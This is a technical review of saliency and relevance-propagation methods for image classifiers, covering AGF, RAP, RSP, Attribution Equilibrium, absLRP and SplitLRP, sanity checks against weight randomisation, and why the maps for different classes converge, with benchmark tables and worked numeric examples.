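AGF next factorizes the layer. It uses the sign of $C$ to sort the layer's locations into foreground and background, averages the channel values in each group, and describes every location as a mixture of the two averages. Suppose a layer has two channels, the foreground average is (0.9, 0.5) and the background average is (0.5, 0.9). A location with the channel values (0.8, 0.6) is 0.75 of the foreground average plus 0.25 of the background average. Its value is the first weight minus the second, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. AGF does this once with the activations to get the term $F_a$ and once with the gradients to get $F_g$, keeping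 only the positive values of each. A further term, $M$, is the positive part of activation times gradient, averaged over the channels.

$F_a$ and $M$ depend directly on the activations, so AGF reduces them wherever $C$ is low:

$$r = A + F_g + \frac{F_a + M}{1 + e^{-C}}.$$

The two activation-driven terms keep 88% of their value at locations where $C = 2$, 50% where $C = 0$, and 12% where $C = -2$.

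Adding $r$ to $C$ changes the total, so a final shift restores it by subtracting the same amount from every unit with nonzero relevance. This works for any $r$. If $C$ is (3, 1.5, 0.5) and $r$ is (2.5, 0.5, 0), adding $r$ raises the total from 5 to 8. Subtracting 1 from each unit gives (4.5, 1, −0.5), which again adds up to 5.

(The fully connected layers use a simpler version, with only $M$ as the added term in one of them and nothing added in the rest.)

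### Results of the removal test

The main test uses VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, on the ImageNet validation photographs. It masks pixels in order of their value in the map, lowest first, and records the network's accuracy as more pixels are masked. A good map keeps accuracy high for longer, so a larger area under the accuracy curve is better. Gur and colleagues ran the test once with maps for the predicted class and once with maps for the target class, which is the photograph's labelled class.

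| Method | Predicted class | Target class | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 26.8 | 26.8 | 0 |
| CLRP | 29.8 | 31.6 | 1.8 |
| SGLRP | 29.9 | 32.4 | 2.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.8 | 39.4 | 1.6 |
| AGF | 38.9 | 40.0 | 1.1 |

AGF has the best score in both columns, but it leads Grad-CAM by only 1.1 points for the predicted class and 0.6 for the target class. The last column is more relevant to saliency bias, because a method whose maps don't depend on the class can't gain anything when the class changes. AGF's gain is smaller than that of CLRP, SGLRP or Grad-CAM. Relative attributing propagation scored 38.7 in both tests even though its maps look alike for different classes, so a method can score very well without distinguishing classes. For most photographs the predicted class is also the target class, so the test provides little evidence about a second object.

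The ablation experiment removed parts of AGF and repeated the test for the predicted class:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 38.9 |
| $C$ alone | 38.2 |
| Without $A$ | 34.6 |
| Without $F_a$ | 37.5 |
| Without $F_g$ | 37.1 |
| Without $M$ | 37.2 |
| Without the penalty on $F_a$ and $M$ | 37.5 |
| Grad-CAM as the added term | 37.1 |

The absolute-influence stream alone gets within 0.7 points of the full method, so the gradients, the factorization and the penalty together add very little. Once these extra terms are present, leaving out $A$ hurts most, which fits the idea that activation-driven terms need something to offset them. But all these numbers are for the predicted class, where the strongest activations usually belong to the right object, so the experiment doesn't test whether any component helps explain another class, such as a cat beside the predicted dog.

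Gur and colleagues also applied AGF to self-supervised networks, which train without class labels. They subtracted the features of an image's nearest neighbour to bring out what is distinctive about the image. For one such network, SeLa, the score was 36.9 without the neighbour, 37.8 with its features subtracted, and 37.4 with them added. Less than half of the small gain from subtraction therefore depended on contrast with the neighbour.

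### Results on segmentation

A second set of tests compares the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the map places on the correct side of the outline, and mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the map ranks object pixels above the rest.

| Method | ImageNet, pixel accuracy | ImageNet, mAP | VOC 2012, pixel accuracy | VOC 2012, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
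| LRP | 74.9 | 69.9 | 66.6 | 40.8 |
| CLRP | 53.3 | 54.6 | 72.8 | 37.9 |
| SGLRP | 54.5 | 55.1 | 73.1 | 32.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.5 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 41.7 |
| AGF | 79.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 | 45.9 |

AGF scores highest in every column, by a wider margin than in the removal test. On ImageNet, the two contrastive methods, CLRP and SGLRP, score about 20 points below plain LRP in pixel accuracy. Contrast similarly worsened the bounding boxes from excitation backpropagation. PASCAL VOC 2012 is a better test of class separation because the network there can recognise several classes in one photograph. On that dataset, CLRP and SGLRP score higher than LRP in pixel accuracy but lower in mAP.

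The threshold between object and background differed between methods. In maps with negative values, including those of AGF, CLRP and SGLRP, every positive pixel counted as object. In maps without negative values, such as those of LRP and Grad-CAM, every pixel above the map's mean counted as object. A threshold of zero suits AGF well because it divides each layer into foreground and background as it works back from the output to the input.

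### Whether the bias explains the earlier failures

Saliency bias is real, but it can't explain all these failures. Guided backpropagation uses activations only as on-off switches, yet its maps are nearly the same for different classes. Grad-CAM does multiply by the activations, but at the last convolutional layer it separated the two objects in Gur and colleagues' examples. So multiplying by activations is neither necessary nor sufficient to make maps class-insensitive.

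Gu and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to the pattern of active units and the winners of max pooling. These are the same whichever class the user explains, so relevance reaches the same pixels each time. This explains which pixels are nonzero but not their values. In the dog and cat example, both units are active for both classes, yet the dog unit's gradient is four times the cat unit's for the dog class and a quarter of it for the cat class.

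*When Explanations Lie* (2019) better explains why maps for different classes look alike under LRP with the $z^+$ rule. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the paper proves that, under certain conditions, the product of many such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. All columns of a rank-1 matrix are multiples of one another, so every class produces the same map except for its overall brightness.

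Adding two layers below the dog and cat units shows the effect. Initially the dog unit has 97% of the relevance in the map for "dog" and 67% in the map for "cat". Suppose every unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other one. The unit below the dog unit then has 59% in the "dog" map and 53% in the "cat" map, and one layer further down the shares are 52% and 51%. The activations in the added layers can all be equal, so saliency bias does not cause this convergence. If each unit instead passed on 150% and −50%, which also conserves the total, the shares after one layer would be 144% and 83%, so the two maps would move apart.

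Strong activations can make the maps converge faster. If one of two lower units is nine times as active as the other and all weights are equal, every unit above sends 90% of its relevance to the more active one, and the maps become identical in a single step. Both explanations can therefore hold at once. Allowing negative relevance doesn't guarantee class-specific maps, since the alpha-beta variant of LRP scored 18.8 for both the predicted class and the target class in the removal test.

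Neither explanation covers guided backpropagation, which keeps negative weights and so isn't a chain of non-negative matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes a common account for both methods, based on how closely the maps align with the input image. It also reports that maps traced from the top 10% and the bottom 10% of nonzero activations in VGG-16 differ noticeably in the lower layers, which suggests that activation size matters there.

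The most direct evidence for saliency bias is in the appendix of Gur and colleagues' paper. They explained the class "cat" for a photograph of a dog and a cat, and examined the parts of AGF separately. The factorized activations highlighted the dog from the fifth convolutional layer onward, and they differed from the factorized gradients mostly outside the cat. This is close to a controlled comparison because AGF treats activations and gradients in the same way, but it covers only one photograph.

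Similar maps can also be correct. In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the example of the blue grosbeak and the grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in their wings. Grad-CAM gives nearly the same map for both because the blue body raises both scores and the network's weights for the two classes are similar. They argue that the problem is the choice of score to explain, not the method. They therefore apply Grad-CAM to the target's score minus a fraction of the similar class's score, by default 0.6. On a dataset of 525 bird species, masking the top 5% of pixels in the resulting maps lowered the target's confidence, relative to the similar class, by 0.192, compared with 0.174 for ordinary Grad-CAM. The deletion score, which ignores the similar class, barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076 (lower is better).

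Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested five methods of the Grad-CAM type on four networks and two datasets. They compared the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most probable classes, and counted a method as class-sensitive only if the median overlap was significantly below 50%, which most methods failed to achieve. Their own method, which removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as the average gradient of commonly confused classes, had consistently lower overlap. They found high overlap even between unrelated classes, whose weights are less likely to be similar, which makes shared strong activations a more likely explanation. But the datasets have one label per photograph. If a picture shows only an airplane, most of the evidence for the second class, even one as unrelated as "barbell", may well come from the airplane too.

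## Ranking neurons by the size of their influence

Relevance maps can be hard to read even for a single class. Nam and colleagues traced the relevance for a photograph of a dog twice, once through only positive contributions and once through only negative ones, and both maps highlighted the same parts of the dog. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ subtracts one map from the other, so most of the large values cancel, leaving a speckle of adjacent positive and negative pixels.

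This happens because a strongly activated unit makes large contributions through all of its connections, whether their weights are positive or negative. It therefore receives the largest share of both kinds of relevance. Nam and colleagues argue that such a unit should rank high even if its effects cancel, because it contributes heavily to the next layer. Their method, relative attributing propagation (RAP), ranks units by the size of their influence on that layer, regardless of sign.

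### How RAP replaces direction with amount

RAP begins in the layer just below the class scores. It takes the absolute value of each unit's contribution to the score, then rescales these values so that they add up to the score again. For example, contributions of 6, 3 and −4 to a score of 5 become 2.31, 1.15 and 1.54. Bach and colleagues had used this split by absolute size as a counterexample.

RAP does this only once. In the layers below, it sends relevance through positive and negative connections separately:

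$$\nu_j = R_j\,\frac{\sum_i |z_{ij}^-|}{\sum_i |z_{ij}|}, \qquad \bar{R}_i = \sum_j \left( \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j + \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\,\nu_j \right).$$

Unit $j$ gives all of its relevance to the inputs that raised it. It then gives an extra amount $\nu_j$ to the inputs that lowered it, and this amount is positive too if the unit's relevance is positive. The layer below now holds too much relevance, so RAP subtracts the surplus in equal parts from all active units in that layer. Here are the steps for a unit with a relevance of 5:

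| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 6 | 3 | −4 | 5 |
| Relevance through positive connections | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0 | 5 |
| Relevance through negative connections | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Equal subtraction | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.51 | −1.54 |
| Final relevance | 2.82 | 1.15 | 1.03 | 5 |

Input 3 lowered the unit by 4, yet it gets nearly as much relevance as input 2, which raised it by 3. A positive value now means a large influence in either direction, and a negative value means very little influence. If the layer has a fourth active input whose weight is zero, the values become 2.95, 1.28, 1.15 and −0.38, so the only negative value belongs to the input that had no effect. Negative areas in a RAP map are therefore areas that the network hardly used, whereas in a contribution map they are evidence against the class.

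RAP's values still add up to the class score, but they are no longer shares of it, because a neuron that lowered the score can't have supplied a positive part of it. The resulting relevances can be misleading, as in the small network $S = h_1 - h_2$, with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and both inputs equal to 1. RAP turns the contributions of 2 and −1 into relevances of 0.67 and 0.33. If we treat the inputs as ordinary activations, $h_1$ divides its relevance equally between them and $h_2$ passes all of its relevance to $x_1$, so $x_1$ receives 0.67 and $x_2$ receives 0.33. But $x_1$ cancels out of the score, so the cancellation that Nam and colleagues wanted to avoid is correct here, and RAP gives the input with no effect twice as much relevance as the input that determines the score.

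Dropping the signs also makes it harder to tell classes apart. Suppose a dog unit lowers the "cat" score by 2 and a cat unit raises it by 3. The score is 1, and RAP gives the dog unit 0.4 and the cat unit 0.6. This is probably one reason RAP's maps for different classes are so similar.

### RAP's tests

Nam and colleagues first compared the average relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box with the average inside it, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. They also turned the maps into outlines and measured their overlap with hand-drawn ones, on 4,276 ImageNet photographs and 1,449 from PASCAL VOC 2012. These are the results for VGG-16, with only positive relevance counted in the outside-inside ratio (lower is better):

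| Method | Outside-inside ratio | ImageNet, mIoU | PASCAL VOC, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.341 | 62.23% | 55.60% |
| PatternAttribution | 0.415 | 58.05% | |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.427 | 49.87% | 43.63% |
| LRP, $\beta = 0$ | 0.474 | 55.78% | 49.82% |
| LRP, $\beta = 1$ | 0.524 | 50.86% | 46.85% |
| Plain gradient | 0.619 | 49.30% | 46.07% |
| Gradient times input | 0.691 | 44.01% | 31.69% |
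| Integrated gradients | 0.827 | 45.90% | 34.39% |

RAP clearly covers objects best, and Nam and colleagues report that the order held at other thresholds. A second version of the ratio also rewards negative relevance outside the box and penalises it inside. RAP's lead grows under this version, where it scores 0.252 and LRP with $\beta = 1$ scores 0.616. However, this version assumes that negative relevance means "unimportant", as it does in RAP. If it means "evidence against the class", there is no reason to expect it outside the box.

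On ImageNet, RAP matched DeepSaliency (62.12%), a method trained with additional supervision to find objects. This result makes RAP useful for segmentation but doesn't show that the classifier used the whole object.

The remaining test does use the network's output. Nam and colleagues set the 4,000 pixels with the most negative relevance to zero, 100 at a time. Accuracy barely fell for the pixels RAP identified, but it fell quickly for those identified by other methods that produce negative relevance. RAP's negative pixels therefore seem unimportant. However, they lie mostly in the background, whereas the other methods scatter theirs among the positive pixels, and changes can disrupt predictions a lot just because they are scattered. Nam and Lee later gave an example using a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey. Erasing the 4,000 pixels that RAP ranked highest, which formed a compact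 patch on the face, left VGG-16's prediction unchanged, but erasing 4,000 random pixels changed it to "shower cap".

An independent comparison found a much smaller advantage. *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić et al., 2024) used ROAD, which replaces pixels with blends of their neighbours and measures how well the network still performs. With VGG-16, removing the most relevant pixels first gave 0.216 for RAP and 0.199 for LRP with $\beta = 0$ (lower is better). Removing the least relevant first gave 0.770 and 0.762 (higher is better). RAP covers objects much better than the older rule, but on this test it is no better at finding the pixels that matter to the prediction.

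On a ResNet-50, RAP did far worse than a contrastive version of LRP. It scored 0.420 against 0.250 for the most relevant pixels, where lower is better, and 0.689 against 0.866 for the least relevant, where higher is better. In Nam and colleagues' own tests, RAP had the best outside-inside ratio on that network (0.166). The results may differ because the two groups handled the skip connections differently, or because a map can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

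### Making rival classes negative

A year after RAP, Nam and colleagues tried to keep its object coverage while separating the classes. Their method, relative sectional propagation (RSP), treats the other classes the network predicts for a photograph as "hostile" to the target class.

RSP starts at the last convolutional layer. As in Grad-CAM, it multiplies each activation by the average gradient of its channel and sets negative products to zero, but it doesn't add up the channels. It scales the result for each class to a maximum of 1 and subtracts the hostile class from the target. (With several hostile classes, it first multiplies the target's values by their number.)

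In the earlier example, the dog unit contributed 2 to "cat" and 8 to "dog", while the cat unit contributed 1 to "cat" and 0.25 to "dog". After scaling, the dog unit's values are 1 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and the cat unit's are 0.5 and 0.03. The difference is therefore 0 for the dog unit and 0.47 for the cat unit. Like other contrastive maps, this shows what favours a cat over a dog rather than where the cat score came from.

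The next step, purging, zeroes channels whose sign is opposite to that of the sum at their location. Suppose a photograph shows a horse and its rider, the target is "horse", and three channels at a location on the rider have the values 0.2, −0.5 and −0.4. Their sum is negative, so RSP sets the 0.2 to zero. Otherwise, that positive value could grow again in the lower layers, where strong activations receive more relevance of either sign, and offset the negative values there. But the discarded channel did support "horse" more than "person", so purging makes the map cleaner by removing some of the evidence.

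RSP then rescales the map so that the positive values sum to twice the magnitude of the negative ones, and propagates the two parts separately. In each layer, it doubles all values and subtracts the surplus equally from the active units, much as RAP does. The total stays the same from layer to layer, but it comes from the rescaling, not the class score.

In the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, using VGG-16 and only the classes the network had predicted, RSP's highest value landed on the object in 94.6% of cases, compared with 94.5% for Grad-CAM and 85.6% for contrastive excitation backpropagation. On the difficult subset, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher, at 92.4% to RSP's 90.3%. RSP therefore finds the right object about as well as Grad-CAM, and its advantage is that it produces a detailed pixel-level map.

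The coverage results depend on the threshold. If every positive pixel counts, RSP's overlap with the bounding boxes is 0.56, against 0.41 for Grad-CAM. If only pixels above the mean positive value count, the overlap is 0.51 for RSP, 0.50 for Grad-CAM and 0.52 for guided backpropagation, even though guided backpropagation hardly distinguishes between classes.

On the ImageNet outlines, RSP reached an overlap of 60.81%, compared with 59.46% for RAP. RAP's original paper reported 62.23% on the same dataset. Nam and colleagues used different software for the two evaluations, which may explain the difference, but the gap between RAP's two results is larger than the gap between RAP and RSP in this comparison. RSP rose to 64.51% after a further procedure fitted its outlines to the image, but that procedure adds information that doesn't come from the classifier's decision.

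### Attribution Equilibrium

Nam and Lee then questioned conservation itself. Each layer only divides up the relevance it receives, so doubling the starting value doubles every pixel's relevance and leaves the displayed map unchanged. If the score is negative, only the signs flip. They saw this as a reason to doubt that the score is a useful measure of evidence. But any backward pass that is linear in its starting value, including an ordinary gradient, behaves this way.

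Their alternative, first called gradient hedging and later Attribution Equilibrium, lets the user decide how much positive relevance to keep. The original name comes from finance, where investors hedge a holding by taking an opposite position. The method starts with Grad-CAM's products of activation and average gradient, but keeps the negative ones and doesn't add up the channels. It rescales the positive and negative values so that each group has the same total size $\tau$, then multiplies the positive group by a number $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the gamma rule of LRP.) The relevance in the next layer down has four parts:

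| Part | Where it goes | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $C$ | Positive and negative relevance, to active units in proportion to activation times absolute weight | $(\gamma - 1)\tau$ |
| $A$ | Positive relevance, to active units in proportion to absolute weight alone | $\tau$ |
| $U$ | Negative relevance, to inactive units in proportion to absolute weight | $-\tau$ |
| Shift | The same subtraction from every active unit | $-\tau$ |
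| Sum | | $(\gamma - 2)\tau$ |

The sum is zero at $\gamma = 2$ and $-\tau$ at $\gamma = 1$, regardless of the class score. $A$ is meant to reduce the influence of strong activations at edges and watermarks, and $U$ is based on the idea that an inactive unit contributes least to the decision.

Unlike RAP and RSP, which spread relevance over the object, this method deliberately concentrates it. On PASCAL VOC 2007 with VGG-16, counting all labels, its pointing score (the share of cases in which the map's highest value fell on the object) was 87.8%, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM. In its maps, 12.5% of pixels were positive, compared with 69.8% for Grad-CAM. Lower values of $\gamma$ concentrated the map further and improved the pointing score. The user's choice of $\gamma$ therefore partly determines the size of the marked region, as tuning does for LRP maps.

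The comparison with object outlines on ImageNet shows the same trade-off. Attribution guided factorization had the higher mean average precision with VGG-16 (0.598 against 0.549), so it ranked object pixels better overall. Attribution Equilibrium had the lower, and so better, outside-inside ratio (0.456 against 0.678), because it put its highest values inside the object.

Nam and Lee also removed parts of the rule, with $\gamma$ set to 2. The pointing score with VGG-16 was 83.9% for $C$ alone, 87.2% for $C$ with the shift, and 87.2% with all four parts. On difficult images the scores were 69.6%, 73.2% and 74.8%. Most of the improvement thus comes from the shift. Because it subtracts equally from the active units, it can't change their order within a layer. Its effect must come through the layers below, where the units it made negative pass on negative relevance.

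An insertion test provides the best evidence that the marked pixels matter. Nam and Lee started with a blurred image, restored the highest-ranked pixels one percentage point at a time up to 20%, and measured the network's accuracy. Accuracy rose faster than with the other methods, so this method is better at finding a small set of pixels that is often enough for the network to recognise the class. This doesn't mean that the values assigned to the pixels explain the score.

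### Keeping the size of positive contributions

Vukadin and colleagues object that RAP's equal subtraction is arbitrary. They also criticise the way RAP and LRP with $\beta = 0$ divide relevance among positive contributions, because each unit passes on the same total however large those contributions were. Their example has two inputs, both equal to 1, and a score of

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-5x_1 + 6x_2) = 1 + 1 = 2.$$

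With $\beta = 0$, each input gets a relevance of 1. Vukadin and colleagues think $x_2$ should get more, since its positive contribution of 6 is three times as large as the 2 from $x_1$. Their rule, absLRP, divides each positive contribution by the absolute size of the unit's total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\left|\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\right| + \varepsilon}\,R_j.$$

This gives 2 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, or 25% and 75% after rescaling. But both hidden units are active, so the score is $-3x_1 + 5x_2$, and $x_1$ lowered it by 3. The proportional rule would correctly give −3 and 5. The new rule ranks the inputs better than $\beta = 0$ does, but still counts $x_1$ as supporting the class. Its values also add up to 8, four times the score. For the unit with contributions 6, 3 and −4 and a relevance of 5, the new rule gives 6, 3 and 0, which add up to 9.

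To separate the classes, absLRP borrows the idea of contrastive LRP and starts with a relevance of 1 for the target class and $-1/N$ for each other class, where $N$ is the number of classes. Vukadin and colleagues evaluated it with their own measure, which multiplies a score for local consistency by a score for contrast. The local consistency score includes how well the map follows the output as they mask pixels, and the contrast score measures whether the relevance falls on the right photograph in a mosaic of four.

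| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| absLRP | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.207 | 0.127 |
| Contrastive LRP | 0.120 | 0.283 |
| RAP | 0.097 | 0.001 |

On the ResNet-50, absLRP and contrastive LRP did not differ significantly, so the contrast seems to matter more there than the new rule. Vukadin and colleagues suspect that the ResNet-50 is less prone to the problem in their example, but they don't know why. Part of their consistency score also uses gradient times input to decide which areas have a high impact, so the score is open to an objection they raise against deletion tests, that such tests only compare one attribution method with another.

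The ROAD test is more neutral than overlap scores because it doesn't depend on how well an attribution covers the object. Removing the pixels that absLRP ranked most relevant left VGG-16 with a performance of 0.184, compared with 0.229 for contrastive LRP, so absLRP found pixels that mattered more. Guided Grad-CAM did about as well as absLRP, at 0.177. These results are better evidence for absLRP than overlap scores are for RAP, even though absLRP gives up conservation.

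### Splitting the network into two rising functions

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, keep positive and negative amounts apart during the forward pass. They rewrite a trained ReLU network $f$ as the difference of two networks, $f = g - h$, that have only non-negative weights. Both are monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output, and both are convex. The predictions stay the same. The construction rests on the identity

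$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b) = \max(a, b) - b.$$

For the unit with contributions 6, 3 and −4, $a = 9$ and $b = 4$. The $g$ part stores 9, the $h$ part stores 4, and their difference is the usual activation of 5. If the negative contribution were −12, the ReLU would output 0, but both parts would store 12, preserving some information about the inputs that the ReLU discards.

SplitLRP applies the proportional rule to this enlarged network, starting from the $g$ part of the class score. For the single unit, this divides 9 into 6, 3 and 0. These values add up to the output of $g$, which exceeds the activation of 5 because the 4 in $h$ hasn't been subtracted. The original network doesn't determine this total, since adding 100 to both parts gives 109 and 104, which still differ by 5. Zimmermann and Loho use this freedom, along with rescaling, to keep the values from exploding in deep networks.

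SplitCAM multiplies activations by a modified gradient of $g$ or $h$, much like LayerCAM, but keeps negative results. SplitGrad uses the modified gradient alone. A parameter $\alpha$ controls the modification. In a single layer, the modified gradient of $g$ multiplies positive weights by $1 - \alpha$ and negative weights by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ this is half the ordinary gradient, and at $\alpha = 0$ only positive weights count. The usual setting for VGG-16, $\alpha = 0.4$, gives positive weights 1.5 times the emphasis of negative ones.

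Zimmermann and Loho chose the layers and settings on 50 photographs and tested them on 566 others. Their pixel flipping test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value and measures how far the class score drops (higher is better). For VGG-16, with up to 20% of the pixels replaced, the results include:

| Method | Pointing game | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, layer 26 | 93.8% | 1.590 |
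| SplitCAM, layer 14 | 83.6% | 2.404 |
| SplitLRP, layer 26 | 87.1% | 1.473 |
| Guided backpropagation, layer 5 | 88.7% | 2.091 |
| LayerCAM, layer 14 | 79.8% | 2.474 |
| LRP, gamma rule, input layer | 68.0% | 1.918 |
| Random map | 45.8% | 1.585 |

The version of SplitCAM that points to the object best is only about as good as a random map at finding pixels whose replacement lowers the score, and SplitLRP is worse. Random maps have some advantage in this test because they scatter the replaced pixels over the image. But SplitCAM at layer 14 easily beats the random map, and LayerCAM at the same layer does slightly better still.

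With a ResNet-18, SplitCAM's best pointing score was 97.2%, compared with 97.1% for LayerCAM. In pixel flipping, they scored 0.880 and 0.890, both below the random map's 1.067. LRP with the gamma rule had a lower pointing score, 85.2%, but a higher pixel-flipping score, 1.737.

Varying $\alpha$ shows the split's effect more directly. For SplitCAM at layer 26 of VGG-16, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the pointing score from 86.8% to 93.8%, while the pixel-flipping score fell from 1.607 to 1.585. For SplitGrad at the same layer, the pointing score rose from 89.8% to 94.7% and the pixel-flipping score from 1.527 to 1.581, which is still no better than random. At this layer, the split makes the maps much better at locating objects but not noticeably better at finding the pixels that the network's score depends on.

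## Whether the maps depend on the trained network

A heatmap can outline an object well without depending on anything the network has learned, because the outline is already in the photograph. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by erasing what a network had learned and making its maps again. If a map looks the same afterwards, it can't have depended much on the training.

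### Replacing the learned weights

Their main test, cascading randomisation, replaces the weights of the layer that produces the class scores with random numbers and makes a new map, then repeats this for each layer below until no trained weights are left. A second version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. The largest network was Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 steps. The others were a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

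Four measures compared the old and new maps. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch and is 1 if they are identical. The fourth compares histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in a map.

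The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed at any stage of the randomisation. For a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same with trained and random weights.

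Two findings weaken these conclusions. Grad-CAM's SSIM on Inception v3 stayed about as high as that of the two methods that failed. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) also reports an error in the original code that kept the guided maps identical when the early layers changed. Its experiments confirmed that guided backpropagation ignores a randomised last layer, which is still a serious failure because the last layer decides the class.

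Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of the bird in the test photograph remained visible after several blocks of randomisation, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high, but the correlation with signs fell to zero almost at once. Four pixels are enough to show why:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
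| Trained gradient × value | 0 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Random gradient × value | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.78 when signs are ignored and −1 when they are included. For other random gradients, the unsigned correlation is always 0.78 or 1, while the signed correlation averages zero. The pixel values alone determine which half of the map is blank. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues also attribute the similarity to the multiplication by the input. Comparing signed maps is fairer for a method whose signs carry meaning, and integrated gradients passes that test.

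Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, point out that the original test sets no threshold for passing. They propose to count a map as changed if its SSIM falls below 0.99. For a whole dataset, they average the change over all layers and images and require at least 0.01. This is very lenient. Suppose a network has ten layers, and randomising nine of them leaves a map exactly as it was while the tenth lowers the SSIM to 0.8. The average change is 0.02, so the method passes, although its map doesn't depend on nine of the layers. (Their rule for a single image is stricter, because it requires a change at every layer.)

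### Training on shuffled labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the networks to memorise more than 95% of them. These networks classified new images no better than chance.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more separate pieces. Guided backpropagation maps changed too, but still gave positive values to most of the digit. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many values changed sign but the digit stayed easy to recognise, so an analyst could mistake a map of the useless network for a sensible explanation.

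A digit on a black background has little besides its strokes to distinguish it from other images. A network that memorises arbitrary labels must therefore use the strokes, just as a properly trained network does, and a correct map of either network should mark them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue more generally that the choice of tasks confounds the original experiments, so these experiments don't fully establish that the failing methods are insensitive to the network.

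### Products of non-negative matrices

The convergence that makes $z^+$ maps alike for different classes also removes the influence of the upper layers. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, so the relevance of the pixels is

$$r_{\text{pixels}} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r_{\text{output}}.$$

To see what such a product does, let every layer have two units and the same matrix,

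$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column shows where relevance goes if all of it starts at unit 1, and the second where it goes if all of it starts at unit 2. Both columns add up to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. The powers of $A$ have these columns:

| Layers passed | First column | Second column | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.61 |
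| 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.45, 0.55) | 0.89 |
| 4 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.563, 0.438) | 0.99 |
| 8 | (0.602, 0.398) | (0.598, 0.402) | 1.00 |

The cosine similarity of two columns is 1 when they are proportional. After eight layers the columns are nearly proportional, so the matrix is almost rank one, and the map is close to (0.6, 0.4) times the total relevance, wherever that relevance started. If a randomised top layer passes down (2, −5) instead of (1, 0), the result is (−1.79, −1.21), nearly the same pattern with the sign reversed. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf saw such reversals after randomising the last layer, so they computed SSIM for both the map and its inverse and reported the higher value.

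The theorem allows a different matrix in each layer. When another layer's matrix is multiplied in, each column of the new product is a non-negative combination of the columns of the previous one. The new columns therefore lie within the cone spanned by the previous columns, and this cone narrows with each layer. The proof assumes that the sequence of matrices has a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The second condition excludes cases in which relevance never mixes. In a 1 by 1 convolution, for example, each location passes relevance only to the location directly below, so the channels within a location converge but the locations stay separate. A 3 by 3 convolution mixes neighbouring locations slowly, and a fully connected layer mixes all locations at once.

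The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so it doesn't show what happens in a network with 16. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices sized like those in VGG-16, the columns of the product became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. In trained networks, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf replaced the relevance near the output with two sets of random numbers, sent both back and compared the results. For most modified backward rules, the two results had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 on VGG-16 or ResNet-50. With the $z^+$ rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in a six-layer network.

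The maps lose their dependence on the class in the same way. For 200 ImageNet photographs, the maps for the correct class and a random class had an SSIM very close to 1 with the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 with the other methods. On one photograph, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" differed by a total of 0.000371 after rescaling. The paper suggests that this went unnoticed because photographs in the usual datasets show only one kind of object.

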